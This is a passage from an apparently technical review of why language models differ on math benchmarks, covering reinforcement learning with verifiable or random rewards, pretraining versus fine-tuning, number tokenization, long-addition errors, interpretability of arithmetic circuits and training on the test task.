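| 64 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 36.9 | 36.2 |
| 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

The last difference on AIME is only two problems out of 30, but the one on MATH-500 is 16 problems out of 500.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k counts lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces a stricter measure that also requires correct reasoning, and reports that reinforcement learning improves results on this measure at any number of attempts. The objection is plausible for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have about a 23% chance of including the right answer. It is weaker for GSM8K, because Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least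 one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of them.

Chen and colleagues reply that a falling total can hide gains. They tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model learned to solve some of these but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, *p* is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already nearly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of solutions that the model tries.

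They then trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. Correct solutions earned +1 and failed ones −1. This experiment only works if the group's average reward isn't subtracted, because subtracting it would reduce every reward in a group of failures to zero and produce no update. Without the subtraction, failed solutions become less probable and the model tries others. So under some versions of the method, a model can learn from failure alone, although it learns only what to avoid.

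Cai and colleagues overcame the same obstacle with a teacher model. They found problems that a model could solve only after many attempts or not at all, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new solution methods may well have come from the teacher, so this result fits Yue and colleagues' view of distillation.

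*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a small model, OLMo 2 1B, through reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256, measured on 128 problems, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems. The researchers also planted arithmetic mistakes in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well throughout training, which suggests that the model's internal response to such mistakes didn't change. However, the earliest checkpoint they tested had already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and the model's mid-training had included extensive practice on problems like those in GSM8K.

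Overall, the evidence favors Yue and colleagues for ordinary training runs on familiar mathematics. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that the current reinforcement learning method mostly preserves the set of problems a model can solve. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a project, ProRL, in which that set kept growing on some difficult tasks and stopped growing on others. The survey suggests that conflicting findings often reflect how well the base model already fits the task. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that a newly learned strategy can work on the training task but break down on harder, unfamiliar ones.

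This dispute matters less than one might expect for explaining a gap between A and B. If the benchmark scores a single attempt, reinforcement learning can put A ahead just by making A more reliable. Reinforcement learning would then be an alternative to both parts of the common explanation, because it requires neither more pretraining text nor worked solutions. But A must already have been able to solve the problems some of the time, and that ability came from its earlier training.

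### Random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model can already do, the rewards may not need to be accurate. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved a lot even when the rewards were random, depended only on the answer's format, or went to incorrect answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model came out.

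There are several explanations:

- **Contamination.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that the training makes the model retrieve memorized answers.
- **Clipping.** The algorithm limits how much one update can change a token's probability. This limit might favor whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of computer code.
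- **The strength of the model.** A model that is usually right writes few wrong solutions that a random reward could reinforce by accident.
- **The prompt.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that an earlier experiment left out Qwen's usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. Qwen-Math is very sensitive to such details, so its starting score may have been too low, and some of the gain may just be a better format.

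Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) got gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used copies of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its training and gave each 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised the average score by even one point. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning, but correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points, but this result is unreliable. Four of the eight runs produced most of the gain, and at some other points in mid-training random rewards lowered the average score by as much as 11.8 points.

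Mao and colleagues also tested whether the later copy improved more only because it wrote better solutions to learn from. They trained the earlier copy, from the end of pretraining, and the later one, from early mid-training, on the same solutions with the same random rewards. When both learned from the earlier copy's solutions, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When both learned from the later copy's solutions, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points. So the later copy improved more partly because of what it had already learned.

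In one experiment, researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included instructions to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a separate line, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without those instructions, no run got above 23%. The model can't have learned mathematics from meaningless questions and random rewards, so it presumably became better at using what it already knew.

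Two models with similar scores can therefore respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning. Pretraining can also have a large benefit that doesn't appear in the base model's score, as with the copy at 3.9 trillion tokens, which would have looked useless on this test.

### Varying the pretraining on purpose

Developers rarely publish enough about pretraining to explain why one model responds better than another. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating all the training text themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems with worked solutions.

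A program built each problem from a chain of quantities that depend on one another, then wrote it as a story about animals in zoos, schools in different cities or films at festivals. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every step was also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 improved but pass@128 never did, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, the result depended on the range used for reinforcement learning. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20. Across these experiments, pass@128 rose by up to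 42%. When the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, the model hardly ever got a reward and made little progress.

The second experiment varied how often one story setting appeared in pretraining. The corpus contained full-length problems in a familiar setting and a small share (0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%) of two-operation problems in a rare setting. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. At 0% and 0.1%, the models failed to transfer their skill to the rare setting. At 1%, they succeeded even on the longest problems, although they had seen only two-operation problems in that setting during pretraining.

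Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harder problems in pretraining. A larger share improved the models both before and after reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning itself added the most when the share was 20%, raising pass@128 on the longest problems by over 22 points. With a larger share, the base model could already solve more problems, so there was less room for improvement.

Finally, they divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, a combination did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone. But with about 8 billion tokens' worth of compute or more, reinforcement learning alone had the best pass@128 on those problems, though combinations still had the best pass@1.

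Because these models are tiny and were trained only on word problems, the 1% threshold probably doesn't apply to a model trained on web text. The experiments are still strong evidence that the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on pretraining, because the researchers changed the pretraining and kept the later training the same. They may also help explain why Qwen responds better to reinforcement learning than Llama does. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which Llama models that had mid-training on structured reasoning data responded about as well as stronger Qwen models.

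### Whether later training can catch up

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that missed useful text in pretraining can make up for it later. It used more realistic models, each with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of pretraining text. One learned from ordinary text, including mathematics and code. For the other three, the researchers replaced 20% of this text with questions and worked answers, which gave these models more CoT training. One of the three got a small set with long, careful solutions, another got a large and varied set with mostly short ones, and the third got both.

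The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the small set of long solutions. On AIME 2024, the model without reasoning data in pretraining scored 8.1%, and the model that had learned from both sets scored 41.9%.

Giving the first model twice as much fine-tuning data didn't close the gap. Its average on four mathematics tests rose to 48.1%, close to the 50.5% of the model whose pretraining had included only the small set, but far below the 64.7% of the model that had learned from both. Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't replace reasoning data in pretraining. However, they tested only one doubling, and the fine-tuning data probably contained far fewer tokens than the 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining (20% of a trillion). A much larger amount of fine-tuning might still close the gap.

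They also say that the lead widens at every stage, but their scores don't support this for reinforcement learning. On the eight benchmarks they used both before and after it, the model with both sets led by an average of 20.8 points before and still led by 18.7 after.

### Dividing a gap between two causes

The GSM8K scores from *Front-Loading Reasoning* show why it is hard to say how much of a gap comes from each cause. They compare the model without reasoning data in pretraining and the model with both sets:

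| | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Gain from fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 59.7 | 81.2 | 21.5 |
| Pretraining with reasoning data | 85.1 | 92.8 | 7.7 |
| Gain from reasoning data (points) | 25.4 | 11.6 | |

Suppose model A had both the better corpus and the fine-tuning, and model B had neither. A leads by 33.1 points. If we add the better corpus first, it accounts for 25.4 points, or 77% of the gap. If we add the fine-tuning first, which is equally correct, the corpus accounts for only 11.6 points, or 35%.

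The two results differ because the causes interact. The size of the interaction is

*I* = *S*(both) − *S*(corpus only) − *S*(tuning only) + *S*(neither)

which is 92.8 − 85.1 − 81.2 + 59.7 = −13.8 points. If it were zero, each cause would add the same number of points in either order, and the gap would have a single correct division.

Some of this interaction comes from the scale. A model at 85.1% can't gain 21.5 points, because the maximum is 100%. If we count errors instead, fine-tuning removed 53% of them after ordinary pretraining and 52% after pretraining with reasoning data, so on that scale the two causes hardly interact. But this doesn't work in general. On MATH-500, fine-tuning removed 54% of the errors in the first case and 77% in the second. (Akter and colleagues also used different test setups before and after fine-tuning, so the gains are approximate.)

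In other cases, no change of scale helps. Mao and colleagues had two copies of OLMo 2 that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. With the same reinforcement learning and correct rewards, the best runs reached these scores:

| | Before reinforcement learning (%) | Best run after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Later copy | 3.5 | 55.0 |

The later copy's extra training made no difference to its score before reinforcement learning, but after it, the later copy scored 46.5 points higher than the earlier one. Reinforcement learning raised the earlier copy's score by 5 points and the later copy's by 51.5. Most of the later copy's final score required both the extra training and reinforcement learning, so the score can't be meaningfully divided into a percentage from each.

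We can still ask what A would score without its CoT training, or with B's corpus, but answering requires all four scores in a table like these. Comparing A with B gives only two of them, and in most cases nobody has trained the models needed for the other two.

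## How numbers are split into tokens and computed inside the model

Models A and B may also split numbers into tokens differently, a difference that neither part of the common explanation covers. Developers choose the splitting method before training starts. It determines which digits a model receives together and how much of an answer it has to produce at once.

### Three ways to split a number

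Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. As Singh and Strouse (2024) explain in *Tokenization counts*, this gave GPT-3 a haphazard set of number tokens, in which 710 could have its own token while 711 did not. Developers of later models mostly imposed a rule. These are three possible ones, applied to the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

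| Method | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit by digit | 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 | 3 5 2 9 4 5 6 | 1 1 8 3 1 5 3 6 |
| Threes from the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| Threes from the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

Mistral 7B and the first two generations of Llama split numbers digit by digit, and so do Qwen models, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 group digits in threes, starting from the left.

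Addition is easiest when numbers are split into three-digit tokens from the right, because tokens in the same position, counting from the right, then cover the same place values. For 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, adding the matching tokens gives 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11, which are the tokens of the answer. When the numbers are split from the left, the first tokens give 830 + 352 = 1182, but the first token of the answer holds only three digits, 118, so every later token is misaligned too.

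The place value of a token also changes with the length of the number. The 830 in 8302080 means 8.3 million, but with one more digit at the end it would mean 83 million. *IGC* (2025), a project to build a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, points out that a model must therefore look at the whole number to find a digit's place, which is harder to learn.

### The effect of commas

Singh and Strouse tested this on trained models by adding commas to the numbers. Commas are separate tokens, so writing 8,302,080 instead of 8302080 makes a GPT model's tokenizer split the number from the right. They gave two models 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, each preceded by eight solved examples. With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's rose from 84.4% to 98.9%.

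Spaces, periods, dollar signs and number signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, so the familiarity of commas from ordinary text probably doesn't explain why they helped. The extra computation that comes with added tokens probably doesn't explain it either, because separators that split the number from the left didn't help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs.

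The errors followed a pattern. In a larger set of 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both ways of splitting when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. When the answer was longer, as in the table, its accuracy without commas was only 8.25%. In nearly all the failures, it got the first three digits right but got the fourth digit, the first in the second token, wrong. The number of carries made little difference.

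GPT-3.5 recovered most of the lost accuracy when the examples showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, which is a simple chain of thought. Some of the benefit of writing out steps may therefore come from rewriting numbers in a form that suits the tokenizer. If so, a model that already splits numbers well would gain less from writing out steps.

On a benchmark with long numbers and no commas, GPT-3.5 could score lower than a model that splits numbers digit by digit, even if GPT-3.5 was trained just as well. The effect was weaker in GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suspect that larger models handle awkward splitting better, but they had to guess the models' sizes.

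### Other formats and scripts

Numbers also come in less familiar forms, such as the Indian format 9,22,436.38. In *1,729 vs. १७२९* (2026), Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues wrote the digits of 336 calculations in 20 other scripts and kept the rest of the prompt in English. Across four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, average accuracy fell by roughly 66% to 87%.

Tokenization could explain some of this, because tokenizers often break rare digits into several tokens each. Reddy and colleagues estimated the effect with a logistic regression that also accounted for the script, the operation and the length of the numbers. They left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it got too few answers right. Each extra token per digit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.82 (*e*^(−0.198)). Writing the problem in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, multiplied the odds by about 0.14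 (*e*^(−1.995)), on top of any effect of extra tokens.

All four models could convert Devanagari numbers into ordinary digits without a mistake when asked to do only that. They could also calculate, but they often failed to do both together. Of the prompt changes that Reddy and colleagues tried, a list matching each unfamiliar digit to an ordinary one helped most. The main problem therefore seems to be that the training corpus contained few calculations in these scripts.

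### Training with different tokenizers

Singh and Strouse proposed a more decisive test: training the same kind of model on the same text with different ways of splitting numbers. Even this test would be hard to make fair, because a three-digit token covers more text than a single-digit one. With equal numbers of training tokens, the model using three-digit tokens would be trained on more text.

Researchers have since run small versions of this experiment. Kreitner and colleagues trained small models from scratch on web text and 30 million examples of each number task, and the models with single-digit tokens consistently did better than those with tokens of up to three digits. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) looked at the tokenizer of OLMo 2, which gives every number up to 999 its own token, so the model has to learn that 47 is four tens and seven units. With single-digit tokens,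 the model reached 90% accuracy on problems with two-digit numbers 6.6 times sooner in training.

The usual view is that tokenization matters because it affects how well a model can read a number. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that how the model has to write a number matters more. To write 578 as a single token, it must get all three digits right in one pass, and the training loss doesn't reward getting only two right. If it writes 5, 7 and 8 separately, it gets feedback on each digit.

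One experiment trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers and independently varied how the numbers in the question and the answer were split into tokens. The digits ran from right to left, so that each carry was available before the model needed it. Models that output single digits learned quickly and reliably, however the question was split. Models that output whole numbers had more trouble learning.

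The final accuracies fit this account less well. These are averages for the five best saved copies of each type:

| | Answer in digits (%) | Answer as one token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question in digits | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| Question in whole numbers | 98.6 | 85.3 |

A model that wrote whole numbers scored almost 14 points higher when it read digits. If only the answer's tokens mattered, the two scores in each column would be about equal. Reading digits therefore seems to help too, although the best copies don't represent typical training runs.

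Researchers rarely consider how numbers are split into tokens when they compare models. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers. Another 83 compared models that split numbers differently without saying so.

### One token for any number

A more radical option is to give every number a single token, whatever its length. How that token encodes the value affects which operations are easy. An encoding called FoNE uses sines and cosines to represent a number as a set of angles, like positions on several dials. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, but multiplying them has no similar shortcut.

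Kreitner and colleagues propose BitTokens, which represent each number with the 64 bits that computers commonly use to store a decimal number. One bit stores the sign, 11 the scale and 52 the digits in binary. A small model with BitTokens learned to compare, add, multiply and divide almost perfectly without writing out intermediate steps, while a model with FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division.

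All these models trained on the same tasks and text, so the encoding must explain the difference. However, they trained on millions of problems for each task, and nobody has yet shown that BitTokens work as well in a large general model. Digit tokens were also better for calculating averages, probably because a model that writes an answer over several tokens has more passes to compute it.

### Errors in adding long numbers

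In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that leading models from 2025 make in plain addition. They asked the models to add 100 pairs of random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and to write only the answer. Every model without access to code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, although GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can produce hidden reasoning before they answer. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

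Many of these mistakes were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by one or more places. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but with the first number shifted one place to the left, it becomes 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits of the answer matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

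The other kind involves borderline carries, where a column adds to 9 or 10. If it adds to 9, the model may carry a 1 when it shouldn't and answer 10 + 19 with a number in the thirties. If it adds to 10, the model may fail to carry. Because a model writes the leftmost digit first, it has to determine whether to carry before it reaches the column that produces the carry.

Here is how many of each model's errors fell into these two categories:

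| Model | Digits per token | Misalignment or borderline carry (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6 |

These are shares of the errors, so a high figure doesn't mean the model made more errors. Claude's errors were mostly borderline carries, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were mostly misalignments. Anthropic and Google don't publish the tokenizers of these Claude and Gemini models, so Bie and colleagues inferred the number of digits per token from the companies' token-counting tools.

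The misalignment errors clearly reflected the tokenizer. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, the width of a full token, while the Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted it by one. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that they split evenly into three-digit tokens.

The problem that Singh and Strouse found can't fully explain this last result. Two nine-digit numbers often have a ten-digit sum, and then the answer's tokens don't line up with the question's, even though nine is a multiple of three. GPT-5 may instead have trouble with the short token left over at the end of other numbers.

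Digit-by-digit splitting did not solve the problem. The models that use it made more misalignment errors overall, presumably because 80 separate digits in each number are hard to keep aligned. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, and that mixing token lengths undoes some of the benefit. The models they compared also differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence about tokenizers than the small training experiments, which favored single digits but used much shorter numbers.

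### How small error rates add up

Borderline carries fit a simple model. Suppose a language model gets each one wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. Its chance of getting a sum with *n* borderline carries right is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9 and nine add up to 10, so about a fifth of columns are borderline. A sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15 such columns. If *p* is 0.02, the chance of a correct answer is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%.

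Bie and colleagues tested this on problems with 15 borderline carries. They set *p* to match each model's error rate, then checked whether the formula predicted where the first mistake occurred. The fit was often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to make a mistake at the last borderline carry than at the earlier ones, so their errors weren't completely independent.

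The formula also shows how a small difference in reliability can become a large gap between models. Suppose A gets 1% of borderline carries wrong and B gets 2% wrong. On ten-digit sums, with about two such carries, A would score 98% and B 96%. On 75-digit sums, A would score 86% and B 74%. A 12-point gap can therefore come from a one-point difference in the error rate on borderline carries, and need not reflect a major difference in training.

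These models all have successors, but Ni's tests suggest that long numbers remained difficult for newer models, except for Gemini 3 when it used extended reasoning.

### Running a program

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code. It usually wrote a short Python program to add the numbers, and it avoided the steep drop in accuracy that the other models had. Its remaining errors came from not running a program or from copying the result incorrectly.

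Adding numbers by running a program takes a different skill from adding them inside the model. Python does the arithmetic, and the model only has to recognize that a program would help, write it and copy the output. If one model could use code or a hidden calculator in a test and another couldn't, the first model's lead may have nothing to do with its pretraining corpus or chain-of-thought training.

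### How models calculate internally

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it calculates. Training produces the computations they find, so these aren't an alternative explanation to training, but they may show what a model gained from its training text. The usual method is to replace some of this activity on one problem with the model's activity on another and see how the answer changes.

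*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) used this method to look for separate pathways for units, tens and hundreds. Llama 3 8B normally answers 347 + 231 with 578. During this calculation, the researchers replaced the activity of the neurons that seemed to handle units with the same neurons' activity during 261 + 512, which is 773. If those neurons handle only units, the answer should become 573, with the 57 from the first sum and the 3 from the second.

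This worked in 51% of the tests for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. Llama 3 8B writes 578 as a single token, so its tokenizer alone doesn't explain the separation into digits. Most of the tests avoided carries. When the researchers introduced one, the neighboring digit usually failed to change with it, which suggests that another part of the model handles carries. That might be one reason models make mistakes with carries.

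In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined single neurons and found what they call a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, while others respond to different features, such as whether a number is even. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its rule slightly more probable, and the model outputs 158 because it fits the most rules.

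About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, accounted for most of the model's arithmetic. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model still solved many of these problems because other rules also supported the right answer. Many rules also applied to the problems it normally got wrong, but they supported the correct answer less strongly.

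Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260. Some of the model's internal signals rise and fall slowly as numbers increase and give the approximate size of the answer. Others repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers and give details such as the last digit. When the researchers removed the slow signals from part of the network, the errors were often 10, 50 or 100. When they removed the repeating signals from another part, the errors were smaller than 6.

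Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe this pattern as a helix:

*h*(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …]

Here *h*(*a*) is the model's internal representation of the number *a*, and *C* is a matrix fitted to the model. Each period *T* (2, 5, 10 and 100) has one cosine and one sine, which together work like a dial. On the ten-position dial (*T* = 10), 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. The number at 180° is 5, the last digit of 15.

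To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's internal representation with the one the formula predicts. For addition, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as inserting the model's real representation of that number. It worked less well for multiplying by 1.5 and for division that drops the remainder, so models may also rely on other structures for those operations.

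These accounts overlap more than they conflict. For example, a rule about even numbers is a signal with a period of 2, and Baeumel and colleagues found such a rule among the neurons for the units digit. It is less clear whether a model follows one organized procedure or adds up many rough rules. Nikankin and colleagues think the periodic signals are only part of the mechanism. Most of this work concerns numbers that fit in one token. In Gemma 2 9B, which writes each digit as a separate token, Baeumel and colleagues found a large pathway for the digit the model was about to write and a smaller one for the digit after it.

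### Whether these mechanisms need pretraining

Zhou and colleagues compared a pretrained GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on addition problems, with the same network trained only on those problems from random parameters. The pretrained model reached 99.74% accuracy, and the model trained from scratch reached 94.44%. The model trained from scratch had no periodic signals and was often off by one.

The difference was much larger for GPT-2 Small, which reached only 53.95% when trained from random parameters. When the researchers gave it the number embeddings from a pretrained model (the lists of values a model first looks up for each token) and started everything else from random values, it reached 100% in all five runs. The embeddings already represented numbers in a useful way because they had been trained on ordinary text, and the network learned to use them by training on the addition problems.

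This supports the idea that pretraining helps with arithmetic, even without worked solutions. But the experiment compares pretraining with no pretraining, and A and B were both pretrained extensively. Nikankin and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of more pretraining by following Pythia 6.9B through its pretraining. The rules were already the main source of correct answers about a sixth of the way through, and the model kept adding rules to its final set until pretraining ended, so more training extended a mechanism the model already had.

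The periodic signals probably can't by themselves explain a gap between models, because so many models have them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found them in transformers, other kinds of language models and older word embeddings. The training data, the architecture and the optimizer (the method of updating the parameters) affected whether the signals were arranged so that remainders were easy to read off. Remainders could be read off no better than chance from an LSTM (an older type of network) trained on the same data.

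The three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied all represent numbers as a helix, but they differ in accuracy. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 6.9B 77.2%. Llama 3.1 was trained on far more text, which may have made the same mechanism more precise, but the different contents of its corpus and its newer design could also explain the gap.

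## Comparisons across many models that try to separate the causes

Three models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, are too few to show which of their differences explains a gap in arithmetic. With several dozen models, researchers can compare those that are alike in one respect, such as training compute, and see which other properties correlate with higher scores.

### Equal practice for 56 models

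Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, came closest to testing the explanation as a whole. They use "training on the test task" to describe practices such as training a model on thousands of grade-school word problems before testing it on GSM8K. This isn't cheating, as training on GSM8K's own test questions would be, but it gives the model an advantage over one that has rarely seen such problems.

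Developers began to mention such practices in their reports in late 2023. Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo were pretrained partly on instruction data, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to resemble question answering. Gemma's and Llama 3's developers chose their text mixtures by testing the options on benchmarks.

The study covers 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Their developers had all published the number of training tokens, so the researchers could estimate each model's compute with the usual formula. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

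*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r* + ε

*A* is a model's accuracy and *C* is its pretraining compute. Below the level *c*, a model does no better than guessing, which gives an accuracy of *r* (nearly zero on GSM8K). Above it, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log *C*. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. ε is the part of the accuracy that the other terms don't explain.

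On GSM8K, θ was 0.191, so the newer models led by 19.1 points. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models for three passes over the same set of about 600,000 mathematics problems with written solutions. The set contained about 200 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of what Llama 2 trained on. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and the lead shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points.

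They also deliberately created a similar gap using only the older models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the same examples for a single pass and left another copy unchanged. At equal compute, the fine-tuned copies scored 22.3 points higher. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups, the gap shrank to 0.6 points.

Pythia was trained on the Pile, which probably contains few exercises like those in GSM8K. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages, and Qwen 1.5 on a corpus that included instruction data. Before the shared fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored close to zero, and Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 for the same compute. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve of score against compute. Someone who saw only the earlier scores might have credited Qwen 1.5 with a better design.

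Practice also reduces the compute a model needs before it can solve any problems. Without fine-tuning, the older models' scores began to rise at about 2.2 × 10²² operations, roughly the amount used to train the largest Pythia model. After fine-tuning on 320,000 examples, they began to rise at 1.3 × 10²¹, about a seventeenth as much. So the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found for GSM8K may partly reflect a lack of practice with such problems.

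These results support a revised version of the common explanation, in which compute and exposure to worked problems account for most of the differences in GSM8K scores among these models. Compute depends on model size as well as the amount of text. Pythia 12B and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 took similar amounts of compute to train (2.2 × 10²² and 2.6 × 10²² operations), although Qwen trained on eight times as much text. If compute determines the score after equal exposure to worked problems, these two should score about the same, and more text would help only by adding compute, as making the model larger does.

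### Whether the fine-tuning hides real differences

Models with more compute still did better after training on the 600,000 examples, so the examples did not completely override what the models had learned before. The equation accounted for about 96% of the variation in the adjusted scores, compared with 90% before the adjustment.

Equal practice could still erase smaller differences between models. The experiment with the older models shows that it removes a gap caused by unequal practice, but not whether it would preserve a gap caused by something else, such as cleaner web text or a better architecture. One could test this by pretraining two models on differently filtered text, fine-tuning both on the 600,000 examples and checking whether the model that was better before fine-tuning is still better afterward.

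In a similar experiment by Akter and colleagues, fine-tuning removed only a little over half of the GSM8K lead that came from reasoning data in pretraining. They used different fine-tuning data, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but theirs shows that equal fine-tuning can leave a large gap.

The fine-tuning may also have worked less well for the newer models. With the standard settings, benchmark accuracy fell for the Qwen 2 models, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and two OLMo models, all from 2024, so the researchers retrained them with smaller parameter updates. To check whether the settings mattered, they used the best of five settings for each newer model and left the older models' settings unchanged. The gap between newer and older models remained negligible, but they ran this check only on MMLU, the multi-subject exam.

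A slightly different regression in the appendix attributes 16.8 points of the newer models' lead on GSM8K to training on the test task and 0.0 to everything else. The 0.0 estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +6. The data are therefore compatible with the newer models having a real advantage of a few points from other causes.

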